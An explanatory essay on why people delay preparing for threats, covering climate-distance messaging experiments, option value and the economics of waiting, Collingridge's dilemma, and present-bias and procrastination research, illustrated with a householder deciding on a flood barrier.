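Campaigners who want people to prepare for a threat often present it as local, immediate and personal. They might show a flooded street in the reader's town instead of a melting glacier. In a 2012 University of Nottingham press release, *Climate change message needs to be closer to home to hit home*, the psychologist Alexa Spence said that climate change is abstract and that "if we make it more real for people" they are more likely to act sustainably.

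The advice to make a threat feel closer assumes that people see the threat as distant, that seeing it as distant makes them do less, and that making it feel closer makes them do more. Climate change is the best-studied case. Most people don't see it as distant, although those who do tend to be less willing to act. Messages that make it feel closer have hardly changed what people do.

### Do people see climate change as distant?

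In *The Psychological Distance of Climate Change*, Spence, Poortinga and Pidgeon (2012) analysed interviews with 1,822 people in Britain from early 2010. About 53% agreed that climate change was likely to affect their local area, and 30% disagreed. Only 32% thought it would mostly affect places far away. 41% said Britain was already feeling the effects, and very few said the effects were more than 50 years off or would never come.

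Climate change did seem distant in other ways. About 46% of respondents thought it would mostly affect developing countries, and 70% agreed that its effects were uncertain. But climate change can affect Britain and still do more damage in poorer countries, and scientists are also unsure exactly what its effects will be.

Later evidence also suggests that most people see climate change as close. Van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute (2023), in *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated*, reviewed opinion polls and concluded that most people think it is happening now and nearby. According to Anthropocene Magazine's *The first megastudy of climate messages hints at what motivates different audiences* (2024), 86% of about 59,000 participants in 63 countries recognised the threat. Most participants came from online or convenience samples, so this figure may not apply to the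 general population.

These results are consistent with the finding that people tend to think climate change threatens others more than themselves. Someone can believe that floods are already getting worse on a nearby river and still expect people on the coast to suffer more.

The mistaken belief that everyone else sees climate change as distant could itself do some harm. Van Valkengoed told the news site Grist that the belief might help explain why people underestimate how much others care about the problem. Politicians and campaigners who think action is unpopular may be less willing to push for it.

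### Do people who see it as distant do less?

In the British survey, people who thought climate change would arrive soon and affect their area and people like them were more concerned about it and more prepared to cut their energy use. People who expected developing countries to suffer most were also more prepared to cut their energy use than others who gave similar answers to the remaining questions, but they were no more concerned.

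Spence and colleagues suggest that thinking about distant harm may help people act on their core values, as construal level theory predicts. A simpler explanation is that some people think it is unfair for poorer countries to suffer from richer countries' emissions. Either way, people can want to act because the victims are far away and have little protection, and a campaign focused only on local harm would leave this reason out.

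The survey can't show that distance reduces action, because the researchers questioned people only once and asked what they were prepared to do, not what they did. The overall distance score also included doubts about whether climate change is real, exaggerated or caused by humans. Someone who thinks climate change is natural has a reason not to cut her energy use, however near she thinks it is. When the researchers allowed for how concerned people were, the link between distance and preparedness shrank by about three quarters.

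Van Valkengoed and colleagues concluded that people who see climate change as more distant don't necessarily do less about it. A newer analysis, *Does psychological distance to climate change affect climate action?* (Langlais, Mauduy and colleagues, 2026), pooled 40 studies with 36,305 participants and found an average correlation of −0.24 between distance and climate action. That is equivalent to a d of about 0.5, though distance would account for only about 6% of the differences in climate action between people. The results varied a lot between studies, so it isn't surprising that some found little or no relationship.

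People who see a threat as close may act more because it feels close, but people who have already changed their habits may also come to see the threat as closer. Other beliefs could affect both. In a survey of 955 people, *Close or Distant?* (2026) found that those who saw climate change as close reported more environmentally friendly behaviour and felt a stronger moral obligation to behave that way. Seeing the threat as close might strengthen that sense of obligation, as the researchers propose, or people with strong environmental morals might pay more attention to nearby damage.

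In the pooled studies, perceived closeness was more strongly related to mitigation than to adaptation. Mitigation means reducing emissions, which mostly benefits other people, while adaptation, such as buying a flood barrier, protects the person who pays for it. If people acted because they felt personally threatened, we might expect the opposite. This suggests that the correlation partly reflects people's general attitudes to climate change, but it isn't conclusive, because the two kinds of action differ in other ways too.

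### What happens when a message brings it closer?

Experiments can separate these explanations by randomly assigning people different messages. *"Proximising" climate change reconsidered* (Brügger, Morton and Dessai, 2016) describes four earlier experiments, none of which clearly supported the advice. One showed one group photographs of floods in recognisable British places and another group similar material about continental Europe, and found no difference in attitudes to reducing emissions. In the most encouraging experiment, posters about local damage increased people's engagement compared with no poster. However, the researchers didn't compare the local posters directly with the one about distant damage, and the posters also described different kinds of damage.

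Brügger and colleagues then ran two experiments. They expected closeness to change what people based their decisions on, but not to make them more willing to act overall. Drawing on construal level theory, they predicted that people thinking about nearby damage would rely more on fear, which is immediate and concrete, and that people thinking about distant damage would rely more on general beliefs, such as scepticism about climate change.

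In the first experiment, 80 British students read about climate change either in the UK or worldwide. The two groups gave almost the same average support to policies to cut emissions (3.58 and 3.54 on a scale from 1 to 5), and their average intention to cut their own emissions was the same (3.43). Among students who read about the world, sceptics saw less risk and gave less support to adaptation policies, such as flood protection. Among those who read about the UK, scepticism made little difference to either, but more fearful students saw more risk.

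However, the questions about risk also differed between the groups. One group was asked about water shortages "where I live" and the other about shortages in much of the world, which could have caused part of the pattern. When students said what they would do themselves, scepticism mattered in both groups, contrary to the prediction.

The second experiment tested whether fear was responsible. Each of 330 people in Britain read a text that mentioned either the UK or the wider world more than 20 times, and watched one of two videos. The frightening video had dramatic music and a car swept away by floodwater, while the calmer one showed a parked car in water. Viewers of the frightening video reported more fear (d of about 0.6), but they were no more willing to act, whichever text they read. The text about the UK slightly raised people's estimates of the risk to themselves and their area (d of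 about 0.25), but it had no clear effect on their intentions or policy support.

The predicted pattern appeared only when the researchers analysed people's reported fear instead of which video they had seen. Fear predicted intentions to cut emissions more strongly among people who had read about the UK. But the researchers didn't assign fear at random, and people who care more about their home area may be both more afraid for it and more willing to act. These experiments are weak evidence that closeness changes what people rely on when deciding whether to act. They are somewhat better evidence that closeness doesn't greatly increase willingness to act, although even the larger experiment could have missed an effect below about d = 0.3.

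Pooling more experiments makes a large effect look very unlikely. Langlais and colleagues combined 34 experiments with 57,855 participants and found an average correlation of 0.03 between attempts to reduce distance and climate action. This equals a d of about 0.06, or a 52% chance that a random person who saw the closer message would score higher than one who didn't. For comparison, *Field interventions for climate change mitigation behaviors* combined ten meta-analyses of various climate interventions outside the laboratory and found an average d of 0.31 before correcting for publication bias.

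The low average may partly reflect weak messages. Langlais, Mauduy and colleagues (2024), in *'Going the distance'?*, note that experiments often fail to make climate change feel much closer. In Brügger's second experiment, more than 20 references to the UK reduced perceived distance by only about d = 0.2, and that reduction could have been due to chance. The 2026 meta-analysis found larger effects when researchers changed several kinds of distance at once, and suggested that the correlation could exceed 0.10 for personal intentions under the best conditions, which is still small. Intentions also don't always lead to action.

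Defenders of the advice cite *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, which tested 11 interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Reducing distance strengthened people's beliefs about climate change more than any other intervention, though only by 2.3%. Writing a letter to someone in a future generation increased policy support the most, by 2.6%. In *Enhancing climate resilience with proximal cues in personalized climate disaster preparedness messaging*, Nobel and Hiscox (2025) count the letter as another way of reducing distance and argue that such methods remain promising.

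But none of the 11 interventions made people do more in a tree-planting task, and several made them do less. *The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide* describes the task as an optional, mentally demanding search for particular combinations of numbers. Messages that made climate change feel closer therefore changed beliefs a little, but didn't persuade people to do tedious work for the climate.

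Nobel and Hiscox have better evidence from their own experiment, which measured what people did in everyday life. Before Australia's 2023 wildfire season, a bank emailed 12,985 customers in fire-prone areas about protecting their homes. Half of the emails, chosen at random, named the customer's suburb. Of the customers who got the emails naming their suburb, 0.96% clicked to learn more, compared with 0.48% of the others.

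The click rate doubled, but that meant 62 people clicked instead of 31, or about one extra click for every 200 emails. Clicking also doesn't mean that someone went on to clear their gutters. The suburb's name may have made fires feel closer, or just caught people's attention in a crowded inbox. Either way, adding the name could be worthwhile for a bank that can do it at almost no cost.

### Writing a story about one's own life

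In the strongest recent success, people had to do much more than read an email. Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, had people use an AI language model to help them write stories about how a policy problem might affect their own lives. Each person first answered questions about their circumstances, and the model used the answers to write an opening. Whenever the person paused, the model suggested a few words, which they could accept or ignore.

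The first experiment had 1,007 American participants. One group spent about six minutes writing about a 14-month wait to see a medical specialist after cuts to science funding. A second group read an expert-written story about a girl whose cancer a new therapy had cured. A third used the same system as the first group to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The second experiment, with 894 people, had the same design but was about a cyberattack on satellites.

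The table shows how many standard deviations higher the group who wrote about the policy problem scored than each of the other groups. These differences can be read like Cohen's d.

| Outcome | Compared with | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness | Reading an expert's story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Closeness | Unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy attitudes | Reading an expert's story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
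| Policy attitudes | Unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

Closeness rose by almost the same amount for both topics, but the effects on attitudes were very different. If one person who had written a story and one who had read the expert's story were picked at random, the writer would be the stronger supporter about 65 times in 100 for satellite protection and about 55 times in 100 for science funding.

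Ashkinaze and colleagues think the difference arose because people already had firmer opinions about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage. Writing a story increased support by 0.32, compared with the expert's story, among people who knew little about science funding, but had almost no effect among those who knew more. This supports their explanation, but the two experiments also used different attitude questions. The first experiment asked only two, one of which was how much American science had benefited the participant over the past decade, and a story about future cuts might not change that answer.

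The large gains in closeness also call for some caution. One question was whether people could clearly imagine how funding cuts would affect them personally, which the first group had just spent six minutes doing. A high score shows that the exercise worked as intended, but not that the threat would still feel close a week later. The researchers measured everything immediately after the exercise and relied on self-reports. For satellites, they asked whether people intended to vote against politicians who would cut funding, but they didn't observe any behaviour, including voting.

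It is also unclear whether feeling closer to the threat changed people's attitudes. Those who felt closer were more supportive, and closeness statistically accounted for part of the effect. However, the researchers assigned people to a task, not to a level of closeness, and measured closeness and attitudes at the same time, so writing the story may have changed each separately. Many participants realised for the first time that their card payments and navigation depended on satellites, which could give them a good reason to want satellites protected whether or not the threat felt closer.

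Some participants became absorbed in their own predicament in the story and thought less about science funding as a whole, while others found the satellite attack too disastrous to believe. Whoever runs the system chooses the scenario, so the method could also make an exaggerated or invented threat feel close. People therefore can't judge whether a threat deserves action by how close it feels.

### Why can a threat feel close without leading people to act?

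One reason is that many people already see the threat as close. Another photograph of a flooded river does little to make flooding feel closer to someone who knows that her river floods. In both As-If Machine experiments, the people who came to feel closer to the issue were mostly those who would otherwise have felt that it had very little to do with them. Messages about distance may therefore be more useful for unfamiliar threats, such as satellite attacks, than for climate change, which most people have heard about for years.

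Prior opinions can also make a message less effective. In the 63-country test, the interventions worked mainly on people who were not already sceptical about climate change. Someone who thinks scientists have exaggerated the problem may see a picture of her own street under water as more exaggeration.

People may also doubt that their actions would make any difference. In Brügger's second experiment, the text about the UK raised the perceived local risk but left people no more confident that they could do anything effective about climate change. That doubt is reasonable when the action is cutting one's own emissions. A householder can greatly reduce the damage to her house by fitting a flood barrier, but driving less will have no noticeable effect on her river. A warning about her street therefore gives her a much stronger reason to buy the barrier than to drive less.

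Some researchers suggest that bringing a threat closer could even discourage people who feel powerless. In a survey of 1,045 adults, the link between seeing climate change as close and intending to act was stronger among people who believed their actions could help. This result fits the idea, but it is another correlation.

Finally, making a threat feel closer doesn't reduce the effort or money needed to act on it. A householder who has seen a photograph of her own street under water may worry more about floods, but she still has to find $2,000 for a barrier. In the 63-country test, a message that aroused negative emotions increased people's willingness to share climate information by 12.1%, but sharing takes only a moment. No message increased tree planting, which took more effort. Another large experiment tested ten widely cited climate messages on 13,544 Americans. Six changed attitudes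 by 1 to 4 percentage points, but none increased donations.

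## When is it sensible to wait before acting on a threat?

Some people have a good reason for not acting on a threat they know is close. A householder is sensible to put off buying a flood barrier if she will probably learn something that could change her decision, and learn it early enough to act on it. If that information is likely to come too late, she should buy the barrier now.

### What the bridge proverb gets right

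Nobody has enough money or attention to prepare for everything. A householder who spends $2,000 on a flood barrier can't also spend it on rewiring her kitchen, or save it in case she loses her job. If she dealt with every danger as soon as she heard of it, she would spend the most on whatever she happened to hear about first.

Acting early can also mean taking the wrong precaution. A homeowner might fit a flood barrier to her front door and then learn from a new survey that the water would come up through the drains.

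Many feared harms never come. In the early 1970s, some biologists thought that organisms altered with recombinant DNA might spread disastrously, and a few physicists later took seriously the idea that new particle colliders could destroy the Earth. Edward Parson recounts in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that both kinds of research went ahead without a catastrophe, though he adds that people could also read this as luck. The biologists also took a precaution they could reverse, rather than only waiting. They suspended experiments while experts assessed the danger, then resumed under tighter safety rules.

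The proverb also holds only if people will know more later. In *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, the economist Robert Pindyck (1998) saw little evidence that time resolves the uncertainty about what global warming, acid rain or the loss of species will cost society, even though researchers keep revising their estimates. He also pointed out that the choice is rarely now or never, because governments can start with limited measures.

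### When is waiting cheaper?

Suppose a surveyor finds a crack in the river bank behind the householder's garden. There is a 20% chance that the bank is failing, in which case it will eventually collapse and cause $100,000 of damage. Reinforcing it would cost $10,000 and prevent all the damage. If the bank is failing, the crack will widen before the collapse, but there is a chance, q, that it will widen too late for her to act.

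In thousands of dollars, acting now costs 10. If she waits, there is an 80% chance that the bank is sound and she pays nothing. If it is failing, she loses 100 when the warning comes too late and pays 10 when it comes in time. The average cost of waiting is

0.2 × (100q + 10(1 − q)) = 2 + 18q

This is less than 10 if q is below 8/18, or about 44%. So she can be right to wait even if a failing bank has a 40% chance of collapsing before she can repair it, because she will probably never need the repair. The table shows how this threshold moves when one of the numbers changes.

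| Change to the example | Average cost of waiting | Waiting is cheaper if q is below |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 + 18q | 44% |
| Loss of 200 | 2 + 38q | 21% |
| Loss of 1,000 | 2 + 198q | 4% |
| 50% chance that the bank is failing | 5 + 45q | 11% |
| 5% chance that the bank is failing | 0.5 + 4.5q | Any value |

If the loss were 1,000, waiting would make sense only if a timely warning were almost certain. If the loss were 100 and the chance of failure 5%, the average damage would be only 5, so a repair costing 10 wouldn't be worth buying unless the crack widened. False alarms make waiting less attractive. If the crack in a sound bank had a 25% chance of widening harmlessly and frightening her into a repair, waiting would cost another 2 on average, and the highest acceptable chance of getting no warning in time would fall from 44% to 33%. She might also weigh the loss at more than its dollar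 value if it would ruin her, which would lower that limit further.

The chance of a late warning, q, depends partly on how long the repair takes. Suppose the crack in a failing bank is equally likely to widen at any point in the ten weeks before the collapse. If the repair takes two weeks, q is 20% and waiting costs 5.6. If it takes six weeks, q is 60% and waiting costs 12.8, so she should start now. Waiting is justified only if the repair takes no more than about four and a half weeks, or about three days if the loss would be 1,000.

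She may have an option between the full repair and doing nothing. If the repair takes six weeks mainly because the steel has to come from abroad, she could pay 1 to store some nearby and cut the lead time to two weeks. Her average cost would then be 1 + 5.6, or 6.6, which is lower than if she repaired the bank now or waited without the steel.

### What is the chance to wait worth?

If the householder had to make a final decision today, she would repair the bank, because the repair costs 10 and never repairing it costs 20 on average. If she could wait and be sure of a timely warning, her average cost would be only 2, so the freedom to wait would be worth 8. Economists call this option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more information arrives. It shrinks as late warnings become more likely, and reaches zero when q is 44%.

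Two papers introduced the idea to environmental economics. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers land that a developer could build on now or later but never restore. *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) examines a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Henry showed that planners who replace uncertain future values with their averages will take irreversible steps too often, even if they don't mind risk.

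Suppose a forest would be worth 60 to later generations with a road through it. Without the road, it would be worth either 0 or 100, with equal chances, depending on how much those generations cared about forests. The average is 50, so a planner who looks only at averages builds the road. A planner who waits can build if the forest turns out to be worth nothing and keep it if it turns out to be worth 100. That gives 60 or 100, which is 80 on average. In symbols, the option value is

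E[max(F, R)] − max(E[F], E[R])

where F is the later value of the land as forest, R is its value with the road, and E means the average over what might happen. Here it is 80 − 60, or 20, so the town should build now only if having the road early is worth more than 20.

Fisher (1997) showed in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that the same formula applies to business investments. He compared the 1974 model with the one in a 1994 book by Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, in which a firm decides whether to build a factory whose cost it can never recover. Even if the factory looks profitable on average, the firm may do better to wait and see whether prices rise or fall. Fisher stresses that waiting has value only because the firm learns something in the meantime. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gave the rule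 that a firm should commit to such an investment only when delay costs more than the information is expected to be worth.

Option value can therefore be a reason to act as well as a reason to wait. In Henry's case, the cautious choice is to keep the forest, which may require the government to ban construction at once. People usually can't recover the money they spend on precautions or reverse the damage they fail to prevent. Pindyck (2006), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, explains why these two problems have opposite effects on when to act. If factories install expensive filters and the pollution turns out to be harmless, they can't get the money back, so the possibility of good news is a reason to wait. If the pollution stays in the air for decades and turns out to be dangerous, nobody can quickly remove it, so the possibility of bad news is a reason to start early. Neither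 kind of irreversibility would matter if people knew the future, because they would never regret their choice.

Climate change involves both spending that can't be recovered and damage that may be irreversible. Several of the models that Pindyck reviewed left out catastrophes, and their results tended to support moving slowly. In one of them, warming built up so gradually that governments could always cut emissions a little more later, but they couldn't recover money they had already spent. Models that included a catastrophe could support earlier and deeper cuts, but only if its likelihood rose strongly with the amount of greenhouse gas. When the likelihood was the same whatever people emitted, the best policy in one model was to pollute more, because cutting back wouldn't postpone the disaster. Pindyck concluded in 2006 that research had not settled whether to act quickly or wait, partly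 because modellers had mostly based their catastrophes on assumptions instead of evidence.

### Why are new technologies hard to control?

In the example of the river bank, the repair costs the same whenever the householder buys it, but controlling a new technology tends to get more expensive as people come to depend on it. David Collingridge described this problem, known as Collingridge's dilemma, in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early on, people can change a technology easily but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they do know, "control has become costly and slow", a phrase Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*.

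Waiting is harder to justify when the repair will become more expensive. If the householder's repair costs 10 today but would cost 30 after the crack widened, waiting would cost 6 + 14q on average, and the threshold would fall from 44% to 29%. If the later repair would cost 50, waiting would never be cheaper, even with a guaranteed warning.

Parson argues that the dilemma is real but often manageable. A new technology can do harm in a familiar way. For example, engineers can work out what a new engine will emit, and doctors may already know what those gases do to people's lungs. The hardest cases have been those in which scientists discovered a new kind of harm from something already in wide use, as when they found that chlorofluorocarbons damage the ozone layer. Even with familiar harms, governments have often let a problem grow before controlling it, as they did with car exhaust. They can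 catch up later only if the environment doesn't suddenly collapse or suffer permanent damage first.

Collingridge recommended choosing technologies that people can correct cheaply and quickly if they turn out to be a mistake. According to Genus and Stirling, this means keeping several options open, avoiding high fixed costs and preferring many small units to a few large ones. He was wary of projects with long lead times and specialised infrastructure, such as nuclear power stations and large irrigation schemes. But small, flexible projects may lose the savings that come with size, and large technologies can sometimes be controlled too. Parson considers nuclear power a success for risk management because a small number of competent operators run the plants and have built in several layers of protection, though he accepts that waste and weapons remain serious problems.

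### Which work should come first?

People who work on a distant danger also have to decide which tasks to do now. In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, the philosopher Toby Ord considered this choice for existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or its long-term future. He compared looking far ahead to being nearsighted, because the further off a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help. Someone could spend ten years on one approach to making AI safe, then find that another danger mattered more or that other researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done at the time was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

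Other kinds of work are more valuable when people do them early. Changing a mistaken plan sooner saves more effort, and people who train at the start of their careers can use the skills for longer. Raising money or recruiting people can multiply the effort available later, and both remain useful if the threat differs from what people expected. Ord suggested, as a rough judgement rather than a measurement, that work of this kind could be worth ten times as much if people did it early.

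He also gave a reason to begin some direct research early, though he was less sure how much weight it deserved. Some problems have to be solved in stages, just as builders must finish one storey of a skyscraper before starting the next. Such research has a long lead time, in the householder's terms, because hiring more people near the deadline won't help much.

One reader objected that people join a movement for interesting work rather than talk about doing it someday, and that they learn things by trying to solve a problem that they can't learn by planning. Ord had accepted much of this, since he thought early research could show whether a risk was credible and help attract support. His conclusion also depended on how much time was left. He relied on a survey that suggested most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away, and the case for direct research would be stronger if the risk were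 closer.

### A test for waiting

Someone who says she is waiting for a good reason should be able to answer four questions.

- What could she learn that would change what she does?
- When will she learn it?
- How long does the precaution take?
- What exactly would make her start?

It is sensible for the neighbour to wait for the council's March vote on a flood wall if she will order a barrier as soon as the council rejects the wall, and if a serious flood is unlikely before the barrier arrives in mid-April.

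Space agencies have agreed on some of these answers for asteroids. In 2018, a group that advises them published *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat*. According to UN-SPIDER, a United Nations programme on space and disasters, the criteria include thresholds of a 1% chance of impact for issuing a warning and 10% for planning on the ground. They also cover the object's size and how soon it would hit.

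Waiting for a trigger makes sense only if it will come early enough to act on. In a fictional exercise described by the Secure World Foundation, astronomers discover an asteroid in 2016 that will probably hit the Earth in 2030, but they can't track it again until 2023. If deflecting it took eight years, agencies would have to start by 2022, before they could check its path. The time between confirming a threat and suffering the harm is called the warning time, and the same advisory group's draft *Planetary Defense Action Plan* (2018) notes that the options for deflecting an asteroid depend on it. For some threats, including AI, people dispute whether a usable warning will come. If none will, q is 100%, and waiting for one amounts to deciding not to act.

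Anyone who wants to delay can misuse this test, because another study is nearly always due next year and a person can choose a trigger so extreme that it will never occur. Parson describes an argument that people overfish partly because political pressure favours optimistic readings of uncertain evidence about how much fishing is safe. He also says that opponents of climate policy fabricated most of the supposed scientific controversy about whether climate change is real and harmful. People may deceive themselves in a similar way when they are really waiting to avoid an unpleasant cost today. If the householder puts the chance of a late warning at 10% when it is really 70%, she will expect waiting to cost $3,800, but it will cost $14,600 on average.

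Writing down the answers before any news arrives makes it harder to change them without anyone noticing. They should include a date on which the person will act if she has learned nothing by then. The written record makes it easier to see when she has departed from her plan, but the estimates may still be wrong, and someone who sells flood barriers has a reason to exaggerate the danger of waiting. If the council postpones its vote from March to September, the neighbour can still decide to wait, but she should first consider the chance of a flood over the summer.

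## Why do people put off acting on threats they accept as real?

A householder can believe that a nearby river will flood, care about the damage, have nothing to learn by waiting, and still not order a flood barrier. Economists explain this by present bias, the extra weight people give to immediate costs and benefits. Psychologists add that people put off unpleasant tasks to feel better for the moment, and that they expect to have more spare time later. Some people also avoid learning or thinking about a danger, so they may never plan to act at all.

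### Why next month always looks better

In the present-bias model, a person counts whatever happens now in full and multiplies everything later by the same number b, less than 1, whether it is a month or ten years away. As with the hyperbolic discounting described earlier, people's plans can reverse as the date approaches, but here the whole drop in weight comes between now and the next moment. Economists first used the formula in 1968 to describe how much one generation cares about later ones, and David Laibson applied it to self-control in the 1990s.

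Suppose a flood barrier costs 100, each month without it adds an expected loss of 10, and the householder's b is 0.8. Waiting a month to buy it would cost her 110, including the expected loss in the meantime, but that feels like 0.8 × 110, or 88. Buying today feels like the full 100, so she waits. A month later she faces the same choice and waits again. After ten months without the barrier, her expected losses equal its price.

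She would much rather buy the barrier today than never, because going without it for thirty years would cost 3,600, which feels like 2,880. But each month she compares buying it today with buying it next month.

If the barrier costs C and each month's delay costs L, she postpones whenever b(C + L) is less than C, which means whenever

L < C(1 − b)/b

When C is 100 and b is 0.8, this limit is 25. If each month's delay cost 30, waiting would feel like 104, so she would buy today.

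The average loss from a month's delay easily stays under the limit when a threat is unlikely in any one month. The $2,000 barrier described earlier saves $25 a month on average. With b at 0.8, she would stop postponing only if it saved at least $500 a month. Even with b at 0.98, which is almost no bias, buying next month would feel like about $1,985, including the $25 lost by waiting, so she would still put it off. In *Procrastination and Obedience*, Akerlof (1991) argued more generally that each decision to delay causes a small loss, but the losses from a long series of them can be large.

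### Does it help to see the pattern?

The householder waits for ever only because she believes each time that she will buy next month. O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, call such a person naive, because she doesn't foresee that she will be just as biased next month. A sophisticated person has the same bias but foresees it. Akerlof had assumed that people were naive and Laibson that they were sophisticated, and O'Donoghue and Rabin complained that neither had argued for his choice.

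A sophisticated householder knows that "next month" may really mean much later. The table shows how different delays feel to her today.

| Months of delay | Total cost | How it feels today |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 88 |
| 2 | 120 | 96 |
| 3 | 130 | 104 |

She will tolerate a delay of two months but not three. Suppose she knows that she will buy in April if she hasn't already. She would wait in March, when April is one month away, and in February, when it is two months away. In January, waiting would mean a delay of three months, so she would buy then. Depending on where this cycle starts, she buys now, next month or the month after.

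Most people are probably somewhere between these extremes. In *Choice and Procrastination*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2000) considered people who know they are biased but underestimate how much, and found that even a small error can be enough to make them put off acting indefinitely. Suppose the householder's b is 0.8, but she thinks it will be 0.84 from next month. Someone with a b of 0.84 would not tolerate a two-month delay, because it would feel like 100.8. She therefore expects to buy within two months, a delay she can tolerate today. She will think the same every month and never buy.

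Self-knowledge also helps less against a slow threat. If the $2,000 barrier saves $25 a month, a fully sophisticated person with a b of 0.8 would tolerate a delay of up to 19 months. Her expected loss would be only $475, but the flood might come in that time.

Sophisticated people, who foresee their own procrastination, may even act too early. O'Donoghue and Rabin give the example of someone who would write a better paper on Saturday than on Friday night. But she knows that on Saturday she would put it off until Sunday and miss the football she most wants to watch, so she writes it on Friday.

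The evidence on how well people foresee their own delays is mixed. In *Sophisticated and naïve procrastination*, Cerrone and Lades (2017) classified participants as naive or sophisticated and had them do a tedious task on one of three dates. The sophisticated participants did it significantly later than the naive ones, the opposite of what the model predicts. If people foresaw their delays and disliked them, many should want to commit themselves in advance. Laibson (2015) notes that usually only a minority of people in experiments do so, and that they rarely agree to pay much for it. Many people may not see the need, but a sophisticated person could also refuse, because committing means giving up the freedom to respond to a busy week.

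Some economists doubt that present bias exists. Akerlof described it as a kind of illusion, in which the effort and expense of acting today seem larger than they are by the person's own standards. Anderson and Block (1995) dispute this in *Procrastination, Obedience, and Public Policy*, countering with the usual economic assumption that people act rationally but make mistakes when information takes effort or money to get. A doorway without a barrier doesn't prove present bias, even if the owner tells an interviewer that she means to buy one, because she may only be giving a respectable answer. It would be stronger evidence if she named a date, let it pass without any change in her circumstances, and then named another.

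### Why a better plan can mean no protection

In *Choice and Procrastination*, O'Donoghue and Rabin show why people who have several options can put off serious precautions but deal promptly with trivial ones.

Suppose the householder can also buy door seals, which cost 20 and prevent 8 of the 10 she loses each month. If they were the only option, she would buy them today, because paying 20 plus 8 in avoidable losses next month would feel like 0.8 × 28, or 22.4, which is more than 20. But over thirty years the barrier would save 720 more than the seals for an extra 80. She therefore plans to buy the barrier, postpones it every month and ends up with neither. People compare long-run benefits to choose what to do, then decide when to do it by comparing today's cost with the cost of a short delay.

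People tend to make more ambitious plans for more important goals, and those plans take more effort to start. O'Donoghue and Rabin suggest that this is one reason many people never get round to planning their retirement savings, though these may be the most important financial decision they make. Importance has this effect only when people are biased towards the present, are somewhat naive about that bias and have more than one option. If any of these conditions is missing, higher stakes make people more likely to act.

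In the model, the householder buys only one kind of protection, but she could fit the seals tonight and still order the barrier later. That would be the best response to her tendency to delay. The seals would already give her most of the protection, though people who say that half-measures distract from the real solution may be right in some cases.

### Which tasks and people go with delay?

The model treats b as a given number and doesn't explain why one task is harder to start than another. *The Nature of Procrastination* (Steel, 2007) pooled 691 correlations from 216 works to find out what is associated with procrastination. The table gives some of the average correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

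| Measure | Average correlation with procrastination |
|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | −0.62 |
| Impulsiveness | 0.41 |
| Finding tasks unpleasant | 0.40 |
| Confidence in one's own ability | −0.38 |
| Gap between intended and actual work | 0.29 |
| Neuroticism | 0.24 |
| Perfectionism | −0.03 |
| Amount of work intended | −0.03 |

Procrastinators plan to work about as hard as anyone else but don't follow through. This suggests that persuading people to form better intentions will often fail to address the problem. The evidence here does not support the popular idea that procrastinators are perfectionists.

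The largest correlation, between procrastination and conscientiousness, is less informative than it looks because conscientiousness questionnaires partly measure procrastination itself, with statements such as "Before working, I waste time". The correlation with unpleasant tasks has better support, because in experiments people delayed longer when researchers made a task more boring or difficult. When students gave their reasons for putting off term papers, 45% said they really disliked writing them, 28% said they lacked the energy to begin, and about 6% said they looked forward to the excitement of finishing at the last minute.

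Steel explains these results with temporal motivation theory, which he had developed with Cornelius König. Its simplest form is

U = (E × V)/(Γ × D)

U is how strongly someone wants to do something, E is how confident she is of success, V is how much she values the result, D is the delay before she gets it, and Γ is how sensitive she is to delay. People do whatever has the highest U at the time.

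Steel's example is a student called Thomas Delay, who gets an essay on 15 September that is due on 15 December. He values a good grade more than an evening with friends, but the evening's rewards are immediate. Suppose that the evening always has a U of 1, and that the essay has a U of 12 divided by the number of days left. On 15 September, with 91 days left, the essay's U is only 0.13. It reaches 1 on 3 December, so Thomas starts work with 12 days to go.

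The theory fits the correlations reasonably well. For example, it predicts that neuroticism should matter little, because general anxiety would make an evening out less appealing by as much as it would the essay. Steel found that the link between neuroticism and procrastination was weak and came mainly from impulsiveness. This is a more demanding test than matching traits to the four terms, because a strong link would have counted against the theory. But most of the evidence comes from people describing their own habits, and it can't show that any one of these traits causes delay.

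### Putting things off to feel better

Sirois and Pychyl (2013), in *Procrastination and the Priority of Short-Term Mood Regulation*, argue that people procrastinate mainly to escape a bad mood. When a task makes someone feel bored, anxious or incompetent, avoiding it brings immediate relief but leaves their future self with both the task and the guilt. On this account, the householder puts off ordering the barrier partly because measuring the doorway makes her think about losing her home.

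The best evidence is an experiment in which Dianne Tice and colleagues put some students in a bad mood before an informal maths test. Those students spent more of their preparation time on other things. Sirois and Pychyl also describe "inaction inertia", in which people who have missed one chance to act avoid the next because it would remind them of their mistake. A householder who ignored a half-price offer on a barrier last spring might find it painful to pay full price now, even though the missed offer doesn't affect whether the barrier is worth buying today.

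Comforting thoughts about the past can have a similar effect. After something goes wrong, people may think "if only I had started sooner", which hurts but suggests what to do next time, or "at least it wasn't worse", which only comforts them. When Sirois asked people to respond to two worrying scenarios, procrastinators favoured the comforting thoughts. A householder whose garden has flooded may think "at least it didn't reach the house" and do nothing to prepare for another flood.

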